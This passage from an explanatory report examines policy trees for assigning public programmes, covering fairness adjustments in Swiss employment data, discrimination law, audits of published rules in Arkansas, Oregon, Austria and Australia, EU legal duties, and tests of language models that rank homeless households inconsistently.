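These ratios are less exact than they look. In the job programme, when Sharma and Wilder deleted 20% of the records, no ratio was large enough. When they deleted 25%, no extra weight was needed, and at 35% no ratio was large enough again. Such jumps suggest that the result of the comparison was due to noise.

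Sharma and Wilder argue that targeting people by benefit would win easily if researchers could predict benefit better. To show this, they ranked people by individual doubly robust scores, which include each person's later outcome, and targeting by benefit then won in all five trials. But they also seem to have used those scores to measure how much the chosen people gained, which almost guaranteed a large win. The result is an upper limit on what better data could achieve, and real predictions may fall far short of it.

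They also conclude that hidden selection matters less than a lack of good data, which would favour large administrative files over small trials. That goes further than their evidence, because they created selection by deleting treated people with the largest estimated gains and untreated people with the smallest. But caseworkers can select differently in different groups, as in the earlier example of young and older clients, and that can put the groups in the wrong order.

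### When need is the better guide

The strongest argument for assigning by benefit is that help which changes nothing does not meet a need. If the office has good estimates of effects, it can still favour the worse-off by giving their gains more weight.

When an office lacks good estimates of benefit, need is easier to use. The office can forecast unemployment from ordinary records, since every client without a programme provides a usable outcome. Such a forecast may be a tolerable guide to benefit, although the nudge experiment with students showed that relying on one can also do harm.

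Need may also matter in itself. Some people think the worst-off should get public help first, even if others would gain more from it. Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that their comparison judges rules only by outcomes and so does not address this view.

Assigning people by benefit can also reward existing advantages. Haushofer and colleagues found signs that widows' households and those with few working-age adults gained less from the grants. If employers discriminate against a group, a course may do little for its members, and under a tree that maximises total employment the places will go to other people. Haushofer and colleagues suggest using other programmes to remove the barriers that keep such groups from benefiting. For an employment office, that means looking at why a group gains so little before accepting a tree that leaves it out.

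Assigning places strictly by need also leaves no overlap in need between people who get a place and people who don't, which makes it hard to learn who benefits. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024) proposes rules that balance helping the neediest with learning the programme's effects. An office could, for example, give the neediest clients a high chance of a place and others a lower one. It would help fewer of the neediest than under a strict cut-off, but more than in a trial that ignores need, and it could still estimate the programme's effect.

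### Two meanings of fair treatment

Weighting people by need does not guarantee that a rule treats men and women, or citizens and foreigners, alike. Bearth and colleagues distinguish two fairness standards, which they take from earlier work on fair policy learning.

Action fairness concerns who gets which programme. It requires the assigned programme to be statistically independent of the group S:

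π(X) ⊥ S

One kind of fairness requires equal assignment rates across groups, so if 20% of men go on a vocational course, 20% of women must as well. Value fairness requires the outcomes under the rule, Y(π(X)), to have the same distribution in every group. Looser versions only compare averages or try to raise the outcome of the worst-off group. *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching* by Körtner and Bach (2023) also takes an outcome-based approach, building a planner's dislike of inequality into the assignment of Swiss jobseekers.

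A course in the local language shows how much the standards can differ. Suppose half of an office's clients are foreigners who speak the language badly and half are native speakers. The course gives each foreigner four more months of work and each native speaker one month less. It has places for half of all clients.

| Rule | Foreigners, months in work | Native speakers, months in work | Average |
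|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Half of each group | 10 | 11.5 | 10.75 |
| All foreigners, no native speakers | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The second rule satisfies action fairness by teaching native speakers a language they already know. The third violates it completely, yet it produces equal outcomes and the highest average outcome. Bearth and colleagues use a similar case to warn against applying action fairness everywhere. They consider it most relevant when a programme helps every group, even if by different amounts. A weaker standard, requiring equal chances only among people with the same language skills, would allow the third rule.

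Value fairness can also go wrong, because an office can make outcomes equal by harming the group that does better. To prevent this, Davide Viviano and Jelena Bradic propose considering only rules that cannot be changed to help one group without hurting another, and choosing the fairest of those.

### How to equalise assignment with ranks

Bearth and colleagues aim to achieve action fairness while keeping the tree readable. Their study covers 64,262 people aged 24 to 55 who were registered as unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. The groups to be treated alike were Swiss men, Swiss women, foreign men and foreign women. The tree could split on age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree. They left out the caseworker's rating of employability because it is subjective.

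Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each person's outcome under every programme, using all recorded characteristics, including gender and nationality.
2. Replace each characteristic in the tree with the person's rank within their own group, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
3. Fit the tree to these ranks.
4. Translate each cut-off back into ordinary units, separately for each group.

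For example, the tree might split at a rank of 0.4 for past earnings. If 40% of Swiss men earned less than 45,000 francs and 40% of foreign women earned less than 20,000, those amounts become the cut-offs for the two groups. The same share of each group then falls below its cut-off.

A yes-or-no item such as a degree produces too many ties for this to work directly, so the method breaks them at random. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of another have no degree, and the tree splits at a rank of 0.5. In the first group, everyone without a degree goes to the lower side, along with one in six degree holders chosen at random. In the second group, only five in six people without a degree go there, also chosen at random.

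The method equalises each characteristic separately, which does not always equalise their combinations. Suppose that in each group, half the people have a degree and half have high earnings. If the same people have both in the first group, but the two are unrelated in the second, then 50% of the first group and 25% of the second will pass a test that requires both. Equalising all combinations would require far more data or stronger assumptions, so Bearth and colleagues accept some remaining disparity.

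### What the adjustment achieved

Bearth and colleagues measured disparity with Cramér's V, which is 0 if group and programme are unrelated and 1 if they are perfectly associated. They tested the rules on records they had not used to fit them. They measured employment over 31 months, and there were no limits on programme places.

| Rule | Average months employed | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 14.53 | 0.07 |
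| Best-score rule | 18.17 | 0.10 |
| Best-score rule, adjusted scores | 18.15 | 0.03 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |
| Depth-3 tree with gender and nationality | 17.91 | 0.46 |
| Depth-3 tree without them | 17.88 | 0.27 |
| Readable tree, adjusted characteristics | 17.88 | 0.09 |
| Readable tree, adjusted characteristics and scores | 17.88 | 0.08 |

Removing gender and nationality from the permitted questions left more than half of the disparity in place. Age, earnings and degrees differ between the groups, so a tree that splits on them still sorts people partly by gender and nationality. When the outcome was employment in months 20 to 31, removing the two questions even increased the disparity, from 0.25 to 0.35. An office therefore cannot show that a tree treats groups alike by pointing out that the tree doesn't use gender or nationality.

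The adjustment removed most of the disparity, but even the best readable tree treated groups slightly less equally than the caseworkers did. This comparison is rough, because the caseworkers left three-quarters of clients without a programme, whereas the trees assigned everyone to one of two courses. Cramér's V also does not show which group got the better course.

Tailoring added almost nothing. The tree without gender and nationality beat a computer course for everyone by 0.009 months, or about a quarter of a day, over two and a half years. Even the best-score rule gained only nine days. Nearly all of the 3.3-month improvement over the caseworkers came from sending everyone on a computer course. Only 1.4% of clients had taken one, so this estimate is a large extrapolation, and it also relies on unconfoundedness.

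Bearth and colleagues conclude correctly that the fairness adjustment reduced employment very little in this application, but that is because the tree had hardly any advantage to lose. If the office had only enough computer courses for a tenth of its clients, equal shares might take places from people who would gain much more from them. Bearth and colleagues leave limits on places to future research.

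Predictions for individuals also changed, although the average stayed stable. Compared with the tree that leaves out gender and nationality, the adjusted tree lowered predicted employment for about 5% of people and raised it for another 5%. Of those who lost, 185 lost an average of 2.2 months and the other 392 lost one month. Both groups were older than other clients and had earned much less, so the adjustment mostly redistributed gains among people already in a weak position.

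### Can an office use different cut-offs for different groups?

The adjusted tree first splits people by gender and nationality, because each group has its own cut-offs. People under about 31 generally go on a computer course. Older people do so only if they earned more than a certain amount, which differs most between Swiss men and foreign women. Two 45-year-olds with the same earnings and qualifications can therefore get different courses because one is a Swiss man and the other a foreign woman. The rule is also longer than its depth suggests, because it consists of four trees with up to eight end groups each, or up to 32 altogether.

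Discrimination law in many countries distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Leaving sex out of a policy tree avoids direct discrimination but may still result in indirect discrimination. Separate cut-offs for each group reduce that risk but may count as direct discrimination.

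Swiss law can be used to argue both for and against action fairness. Bearth and colleagues support it by citing Article 8 of the Federal Constitution, which makes everyone equal before the law. But the article also forbids discrimination on grounds including origin and gender, so a man who misses a course because of his group's cut-off could cite it against the tree. It also requires lawmakers to ensure that men and women are equal in practice, which could help justify different cut-offs by gender but not by nationality.

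The United States has banned a similar method in hiring. In the 1980s, many public employment offices ranked jobseekers by aptitude test score within their racial group before referring them to employers. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibited adjusting scores or using different cut-offs in employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban does not cover Swiss training courses, but it shows that lawmakers may reject separate cut-offs even when they are meant to equalise opportunities.

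European case law gives weight to whether a preference rule allows exceptions. In 1995, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women for promotion over equally qualified men. Two years later, it accepted a similar rule that took individual candidates' circumstances into account. By analogy, separate cut-offs might be easier to defend if caseworkers could depart from them, although training places raise different questions from promotions. Much would also depend on whether the course a client misses is better than the one they get.

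The random draws are easier to defend legally, since chance favours no group, but they are hard to explain to a client, because two women with identical records can get different courses and neither can do anything about it. Like the random share described earlier, the draws also let the office compare the two courses without relying on unconfoundedness.

An office may be able to avoid separate cut-offs. Many trees often have nearly the same value, so it could fit many that do not use gender or nationality, discard those that perform clearly worse, and choose the one with the least disparity. It would use the protected characteristics to compare trees but not to assign anyone. This will not always work, since every good tree may rely on earnings or degrees. In the Swiss data, though, the office could have sent everyone on the same course and lost only a quarter of a day of work per client.

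## What an auditor can and cannot check in a published tree

An office that chooses one tree from many of nearly equal value knows which ones it rejected, but outsiders see only the tree it publishes. They can follow every question in that tree, which is a major reason to use short trees in public services. How much they can verify depends on what the office claims about the tree.

### Readable, explained, auditable and contestable

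A rule is readable if a person can apply it by hand and get the same programme as the computer. An explanation tells one client why they got their result. A rule is auditable if someone independent of the office can use records to check whether a claim about it is true. A client can contest a decision if someone with the power to change it must consider the objection.

A rule can be readable, checkable or open to appeal without being all three. Nobody can read a best-score rule built from a thousand causal trees, but an auditor who has the data and the code can recompute every score. A three-question tree is easy to read, but an auditor needs further records to check whether it helps anyone. A client may understand exactly why the office refused them a course and still have nobody to appeal to.

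The usual argument for short trees has three premises:

1. The whole rule is visible.
2. People can check a visible rule.
3. A rule that people have checked is safer to use.

### Is the whole rule visible?

Software usually assigns clients, and it may not match the printed rule. In 2016, the US state of Arkansas began using an algorithm to set disabled people's hours of home care, which nurses had decided until then. It used about 60 answers from an assessment to place each person in one of 23 groups. The method came from a published classification with branching questions, much like a large tree.

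Colin Lecher described what followed in *The Verge* in 2018. The state cut the weekly care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours to 32. A lawsuit then revealed that the software company had installed a version that ignored problems related to diabetes, and that the code also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. Hundreds of people got the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. In 2018, a judge ordered a stop to the method because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change.

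Mistakes like these are much easier to find in a short tree, although reading the published classification would not have exposed either one. A depth-three tree contains at most seven questions, so an auditor needs at most 14 tests to run an invented client through the software on each side of every cut-off. The auditor can then change the other fields to confirm that they make no difference. Sixty yes-or-no items have more than a billion billion possible combinations of answers, too many to test individually.

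The auditor can also compare real decisions with the printed tree. If a random sample of 300 decisions contains no mismatch, the auditor can be 95% confident that the software departs from the tree in fewer than about 1% of cases. But more than half of such samples would include no one affected by a fault that affects one client in 500. The Arkansas faults affected people with particular conditions, so an auditor should also deliberately test rare types of client.

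A tree's result also depends on the answers entered into it. Lecher reports that an Arkansas assessor recorded no foot problems for one person because that person was an amputee. Software can apply a rule correctly to an answer like this and still give a senseless result.

The first premise is therefore true of the printed tree but not necessarily of the system that uses it. That system also includes how the questions are defined, how missing answers are handled, and what the office does when a course is full.

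### What the tree alone can settle

An auditor with only the printed tree can check whether it gives every possible client exactly one programme and whether its questions include a characteristic that the law forbids. The auditor can also describe who belongs in each end group, but needs client data to count them. Anyone with a client's record can check whether the office followed the tree for that client.

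These checks are useful, and many public decisions would fail them. But Bearth and colleagues showed that a tree can treat men and women differently even when none of its questions refers to sex.

### Auditing the Oregon tree

The depth-two tree that Bodory and colleagues fitted to Oregon's Medicaid lottery, to raise the share of people who see a doctor, is small enough to check here. With places for about half of the people, the text of the article describes this rule:

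- **Under 36:** no Medicaid.
- **37 to 51:** Medicaid.
- **Over 51, in a metropolitan area:** Medicaid.
- **Over 51, elsewhere:** no Medicaid.

The first check shows that the description leaves out people who are exactly 36, probably because of a slip in the wording.

The second discrepancy matters more. A table in the appendix gives Medicaid to people over 51 whose metropolitan indicator is 0, which would normally mean that they live outside a metropolitan area, so the text and the table seem to give opposite rules for older people. About three-quarters of the people on the lottery list lived in metropolitan areas, so the two versions cover quite different numbers of people, and only one is likely to match the reported coverage of 46%. An auditor with the data could check which version the computer fitted.

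If the text is right, a state that refuses Medicaid to a 55-year-old in a small town could truthfully say, "You are over 51 and live outside a metropolitan area. With the same record in Portland, you would have been covered." Few algorithms allow such a clear explanation, and the applicant can check it. In the Oregon data, whether someone lives in a metropolitan area is based on the ZIP code they gave when they joined the lottery list, so someone who gave an old address would have a good objection.

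The applicant will probably ask next why living in a small town should matter. It matters because the estimated effect of Medicaid on doctor visits was too small in this group to justify one of the limited places. The tree contains neither that estimate nor its margin of error. The reason for the low estimate is also unknown. If there are few doctors nearby, for instance, the applicant may need a clinic as well as insurance, and the low estimate would reflect poor services rather than little need.

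The state also could not honestly tell this applicant that they would gain less than a 40-year-old who got a place, because the tree compares averages over groups. It could not say that Medicaid would do little for the applicant either. The lottery showed that Medicaid also reduced medical debt, which is not counted in a tree that maximises doctor visits.

This rule was also not the only one the evidence supported. A depth-three tree by Bodory and colleagues adds an estimated 0.6 percentage points and also splits on sex and household size, so it might treat the same applicant differently. They did not test how much their trees change from one sample to another.

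Hidden selection is less of a worry here than in an employment office, because a lottery decided who could apply. But when the lottery drew one person, everyone in the household could apply, so people in larger households were more likely to be allowed to. The scores therefore have to adjust for household size, even though the two-question tree doesn't use it. An auditor would have to read the code to check whether they do.

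### The records an audit needs

Any policy tree leaves similar questions open. To answer them, an auditor needs records that the office may never have planned to keep.

| Claim | Records needed to check it |
|---|---|
| The software applies the printed tree | Code, version history, and each client's answers and result |
| The questions mean what they seem to mean | Definitions, coding and rules for missing answers |
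| The analyst computed the scores correctly | Past records, fitted models and the code that produced them |
| Hidden selection does not explain the gain | An account of how caseworkers chose, placebo tests and a sensitivity analysis |
| Clients do better than under present practice | Results on records set aside and, later, a randomised comparison |
| The office did not pick the tree to suit itself | Every outcome, list of questions and depth it tried, with the trees it rejected |
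| Staff follow the tree | Overrides, unfilled places, complaints and their results |

The log of rejected trees is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose an office fits 50 trees with nearly the same estimated value and publishes the one that sends the most people to a course it has already paid for. Nobody could detect this from the published tree, which also doesn't show how the office chose the outcome and period.

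Even complete records cannot show how much hidden selection there was. That takes new evidence, such as a random share of assignments.

Many of the records are also confidential. An office can publish its tree, code and list of rejected trees, but not its clients' health and work histories. An independent body with access to the data would have to do the checks that require those histories.

### Rudin's case for readable models

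The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable rules in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. A common alternative is to keep a complex model and add a simpler one to explain its results. Rudin objects that the simple model cannot match the complex one in every case, because then the complex one would be unnecessary. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for a tenth of people.

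Rudin also argues that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful characteristics. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to forecast reoffending. A short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences was about as accurate. COMPAS can use more than 100 items of information, and a typing error in any of them could change the score without anyone noticing.

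The objection to explanations added after the fact applies fully to allocation rules. An optimal policy tree is the rule itself, so the path a client follows through it is the actual reason for their assignment. A tree that imitates a best-score rule would sometimes give clients false reasons.

The claim about accuracy applies less well to assigning programmes. An analyst can check a forecast of reoffending against what each person later did, but cannot check a programme's estimated benefit for one person in the same way. In the German simulation, short trees also seemed to lose much of the gain.

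### Do readable rules help people catch mistakes?

The third premise is that people who can see a rule will notice when it goes wrong. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Some saw how the model weighted each feature, and others saw only its prediction. The models used either two or eight features and made identical predictions.

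Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting what it would do, but they did not follow its advice more closely when it was good. For unusual flats, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, people who saw a model's workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted them from the flat's strange features.

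This is a serious problem for the third premise, though caseworkers, unlike the online participants, know the subject, see the same rule every day and meet the client. The experiments also used weighted sums rather than trees. The results still suggest that an office should test whether its staff catch errors instead of assuming that they will because the tree is readable.

Bearth and colleagues cite contrary evidence from experiments by Julian Senoner and others (2024), in which transparent algorithms helped experts accept accurate recommendations and reject inaccurate ones. But in those experiments, factory workers and radiologists looked at images on which a heat map marked the suspicious areas. The heat map is an explanation added to a complex model, the approach that Rudin opposes. It directs attention to the case in hand, whereas a printed tree directs attention to the two or three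 facts it uses and away from everything else about the client.

An office could cheaply test its caseworkers by giving them invented cases, some with an obviously unsuitable assignment, and counting how many of those assignments they correct with and without the tree in front of them.

### Austria's published coefficients

Austria's employment service built an algorithm that used statistical equations, rather than a policy tree, to forecast each jobseeker's chances of finding work and sort people into high, medium and low groups. It did not estimate how much a programme would help them. The service published some of the equations in 2018.

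In the best-known one, being a woman had a coefficient of −0.14, and a woman with caring duties lost another 0.15. Caring duties did not count against men. For someone over 50 the coefficient was −0.70. These numbers apply to the logarithm of the odds, so anyone with a calculator can work out what they mean. If a man under 30 has a 50% chance of work, a woman with caring duties and otherwise the same record has

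odds = e^(−0.14 − 0.15) ≈ 0.75, or a 43% chance

A man over 50 with otherwise the same record has a 33% chance.

Critics said that the algorithm built existing discrimination into public services. The service answered that the equation described the labour market as it was, and that a lower forecast could get a woman more support by moving her from the high group to the medium one. Publishing the equation made this argument possible but did not help settle whether the support worked for anyone in the medium group.

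The legal dispute was about who actually made the decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Public authorities can make such decisions if a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. Austria's data protection authority banned the algorithm in August 2020 because its use lacked a sufficient legal basis, and the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December.

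Three years later, in case C-634/21 on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank that receives the score draws strongly on it. An official's signature at the end is therefore not enough to avoid Article 22. Two weeks later, on 21 December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set aside the earlier ruling on the jobseeker algorithm. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) examine both decisions.

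The case went back to the lower court, which ruled for the employment service again on 1 September 2025. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the court relied on the role of the advisers, who had to interview each client, could correct the algorithm's result, and had training in what it missed, such as motivation, debts and housing problems. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and managers could see if an adviser always accepted its results.

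The data protection authority had warned that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendation. The court saw no sign of this, but the service had only run a voluntary pilot. The ruling therefore rests more on instructions and planned controls than on evidence of what advisers do under daily pressure.

The Austrian Public Employment Service (AMS) had to delete the data, so in practice it has no tool left to use. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* calls the project permanently dead, but Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the court's decision as support for continued use of the tool.

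### Australia's aged-care algorithm

In Australia, aged care assessors can see that an algorithm's result is wrong and still be unable to change it. They record an older person's needs in the Integrated Assessment Tool, which then determines the person's level of funding for care at home and place in the queue. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports from a Senate hearing that assessors have had no power to override the tool's results since 1 November 2025.

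The government argues that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently. Consistency is a reasonable aim, since two assessors with full discretion may treat the same person differently, but it is compatible with letting someone correct errors.

On 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that the health department had administered its system for aged-care decisions unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the Ombudsman's view that, without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could reproduce the results from it. Even a rule made of explicit steps can therefore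 be impossible to audit if the published account leaves out details.

The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct. The department cites 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 later assessments as evidence of testing, but the Ombudsman replied that the trials used earlier versions of the tool. Aged Care Insite notes that no studies show how well the assessments predict the services people use or how they fare.

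The tool also combines 11 instruments. If each one independently gave a wrong result for 5% of people, 43% of people would have at least one error in their assessment (1 − 0.95¹¹ = 0.43), though many of those errors would not change the funding level. Short trees have an advantage here, because with three equally accurate questions the share of people with at least one error would be 14%.

Aged Care Guide (2026) reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while 215 applicants withdrew and 102 had no legal standing. Excluding the last two groups, reviewers changed or set aside 59% of decisions. This is not an error rate for the whole system, because people with a strong case are more likely to ask for a review. It does show that review finds mistakes that a published rule does not prevent.

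Pressure for a human override grew during 2026. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that the Senate passed an opposition bill to restore the override, although the governing Labor party voted against it, and that the minister promised a separate mechanism. In October, assessors still could not substitute their own decisions. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, reports that in November a Senate committee called for immediate changes to the law. The government plans to introduce a review route for exceptional circumstances from January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms should report in the first half of that year.

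### What EU law requires

The GDPR gives clients subject to an automated decision a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to a customer in Austria whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the company that ran the check must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Providing only a formula is not enough, but the company may meet the requirement by showing how far different data would have changed the result.

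With a short tree, the office can easily name the client's path and the nearest answer that would have led to a different assignment. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* emphasises that the purpose of the explanation is to let people challenge a decision, so the client also needs to know which record each answer came from.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), confirmed in June that this right applies only to automated decisions in the sense of Article 22. A tree's output counts as such a decision if it plays a decisive role in what somebody else decides. If a caseworker really decides and the tree only advises, the client may not have this right to learn the tree's logic, though other laws may still oblige the office to give reasons.

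A client may also struggle to obtain the estimates behind a tree. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026) describes another ruling from June that general statistics fed into a credit score are not in themselves personal data. By the same reasoning, the average effect of a course on an end group would probably fall outside a client's right of access. An auditor would need a different legal power to obtain it.

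The EU's AI Act comes closer to providing one. It treats a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or if it assigns people to vocational training institutions. Systems for recruiting and managing workers also count as high-risk. The duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

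The Act probably covers a tree that a computer fitted to data and that software applies, but it generally does not cover rules written entirely by people, even if the two look the same in print.

| Legal duty | What a short tree provides | What the office still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: explain an automated decision | The client's path and the answers that would change it | Show where the client's data came from, in plain language |
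| GDPR: safeguards for automated decisions | A clear target for an objection | Give someone the authority and time to change the result |
| AI Act: technical documentation | The general logic of the rule | Record the aim, assumptions, design choices and tests |
| AI Act: data governance | The list of characteristics the rule uses | Examine the past records for gaps and bias |
| AI Act: logs and human oversight | Assignments that staff can retrace by hand | Keep the logs, and train staff to notice and correct errors |

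The documentation duty is the most useful one for an auditor, because it covers what the system is designed to optimise and the assumptions behind it. The Act also requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. That test is less clear for an allocation rule than for a forecast, because no record shows how a client would have fared in another programme.

None of these duties expressly requires the office to show that clients do better under the tree than under its caseworkers. An office could document its aim, explain every assignment and let staff override the result, and still send everyone in an end group on a course that reduces each person's time in work by a month.

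## When an AI system does the assigning

The checks described so far assume that the published tree decides who gets which programme. If an office uses an AI system to assign people, a tree can be used in one of three ways.

| Job of the tree | What picks a client's programme | What the client can learn from the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The tree; AI only estimates effects and proposes trees | The actual reason for the assignment |
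| Limit | The AI system, within bounds set by the tree | Which programmes were possible, but not why the system picked one |
| Summary | The AI system; an analyst later fits a tree that imitates it | What the system usually does with similar people |

All three trees can look the same in print, so an office that publishes one has to state which job it does.

### AI that proposes trees

An AI system changes the assignment process least when it only estimates effects and proposes trees, because the tree still assigns everyone and an auditor can check it like any other tree.

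The main new risk is the number of trees an AI system can try. Suppose it proposes 1,000 trees, none better than present practice, and the office tests each on the same 10,000 records set aside for testing. In the earlier example, the estimated gain from such a test had a standard error of 0.17 months. If the errors were independent, the best of the 1,000 trees would appear to gain about 0.55 months by luck. Many of the trees would resemble each other, so the apparent gain would be smaller, but it could still exceed the gains in the Flemish and Swiss simulations. The office can guard against this by keeping a separate set of records that the AI system never sees and testing only the final tree on it.

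### What 95% agreement leaves out

A tree that summarises an AI system raises a different problem, because the system can depart from it. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the two agree:

fidelity = cases in which summary and system pick the same programme ÷ all cases

With a fidelity of 95% and 100,000 clients, something other than the published rule decides the programme for

100,000 × (1 − 0.95) = 5,000 people

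The clients on whom the tree and the AI system disagree may all be of one kind. If 10,000 clients need an interpreter and all 5,000 disagreements fall among them, fidelity is 50% for this group and 100% for everyone else. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for reasoning about such explanations, defines fidelity separately for each end group of a tree. This helps only if the disagreements are concentrated in a few end groups. Clients who need an interpreter may be spread across all of them, so an auditor should also calculate fidelity for groups that the tree does not use.

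A tree can have high fidelity even if it explains nothing about who gets a place. In the Flemish simulation with existing places, the best-score rule left about 94% of people without a programme, so a tree that gives nobody a programme would have a fidelity of about 94% despite being wrong about everyone who got a place. Fidelity among the people the rule gives a place is a better measure.

### Extracting a tree from a larger model

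*Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) compares ways to summarise a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. An analyst can fit a new tree to the forest's predictions, pick the most representative tree in the forest, or build an artificial tree to represent the whole forest. The exact search used for optimal trees can also produce a summary. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that the analyst replaces the real outcomes with the larger model's outputs, and the search then finds the most faithful tree of the permitted size.

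A model made of trees can be summarised exactly. In 2020 Thibaut Vidal and Maximilian Schiffer published an algorithm that turns a forest, a model that combines many trees, into the smallest single tree with identical outputs. But that tree may still be far too large to read, and the method does not apply to language models, the AI systems that process text and run chatbots.

A language model can also do the summarising. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model examined 32 medical prediction models only by querying them, which typically took 16 minutes, and then wrote a simpler version of each. Its versions reproduced the models' outputs with an average R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's versions. The language model did worst on neural networks, where the lowest average for any one model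 was 0.923.

R² measures how close two sets of numbers are, which is not the same as how often they lead to the same decision. Suppose an office helps everyone whose forecast is above the median, and the forecasts from the model and its summary follow a joint bell curve. The share of people for whom the two disagree is then

arccos(√R²) / π

About 5% of people get a different decision when R² is 0.976, and about 9% do when it is 0.923. A fit that appears excellent can therefore change the decision for 5,000 out of 100,000 people.

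Summaries usually get worse as the model gets more complex. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) looked at summaries that only need to be accurate for people similar to a given person. Even on this easier task, the fidelity of ordinary trees and linear formulas fell sharply as the neural networks grew deeper. Trees with "soft" splits lost less fidelity, but a soft split sends each person partly down both branches, so nobody can follow a single path by hand.

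A faithful summary of a larger model may also lose what made that model worth using. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear formulas to neural networks that predicted numerical outcomes. Some formulas matched a network closely but lost its accuracy advantage over simpler models. In several cases they predicted worse than a linear formula fitted directly to the data. An office that wants a readable rule should therefore fit the tree to scores for each programme rather than to an AI system's choices, and use the tree itself to assign people.

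### Language models that rank homeless households

The most detailed tests of language models in this role concern homelessness services, where caseworkers decide who gets scarce housing. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires from 1,584 households in St. Louis. They asked two small models which of two households should get the more intensive housing, repeated this for about 40% of all possible pairs, and calculated a complete ranking from the answers. They ranked single adults, families and young people separately, and ran the whole process twice for each model.

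The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

| | Llama, run 1 against run 2 | DeepSeek, run 1 against run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A household near the top of one list could easily be near the bottom of the next. This may be partly because each run compared different pairs. But the reasons for the rankings also seemed to change. When the researchers looked for the answers that best explained each ranking, the top five hardly overlapped between runs. Unanswered questions often had a large influence.

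The rankings were also almost unrelated to the two scoring systems that St. Louis used, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22. To compare both the rankings and the scores with caseworkers' decisions, the researchers measured how often each placed a household that received intensive housing above one that did not. Chance would give 50%. For single adults, the city's main questionnaire score reached 69%, while the language models ranged from 51% to 62%. For families and young people, neither the models nor the official scores did much better than chance.

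A model that disagrees with these benchmarks is not necessarily wrong, because neither benchmark shows which households would benefit. Critics have accused the questionnaire of bias, and Pokharel and colleagues cite their earlier finding that caseworkers sometimes favoured less vulnerable households that gained more from intensive help. Disagreement between two runs of the same model is harder to justify, because at most one of two very different rankings can be right.

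The researchers gave larger models, including GPT-4, an easier task with ten published pairs of households. Most answered consistently when shown the same pair again. Given only household data, they sometimes favoured the household in greater need and sometimes the one more likely to stay housed. Given only forecasts of who would become homeless again, GPT-3.5 consistently favoured the households at higher risk, while the others consistently favoured those at lower risk. If an office does not state its aim, the choice between need and expected outcome therefore depends on which model it buys.

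### Contradictions and unstable rankings

A follow-up covered emergency patients as well. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, distinguish two kinds of inconsistency. A model contradicts itself within a run if it puts Anna before Ben, Ben before Carla and Carla before Anna. It is unstable between runs if it produces a different ranking each time. The first kind has a standard measure:

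ζ = 1 − (contradictory groups of three ÷ the largest possible number of them)

A ζ of 1 means no contradictions. Flipping a coin for each pair makes a quarter of all groups of three contradictory, which gives a ζ of about 0 in a long list. If a tenth of the groups are contradictory, ζ is about 0.6.

Of three small models, Llama had the fewest contradictions on all four datasets. Qwen gave the most stable rankings on all four but had the most contradictions on three. An office would have picked Llama if it measured only contradictions and Qwen if it measured only ranking stability.

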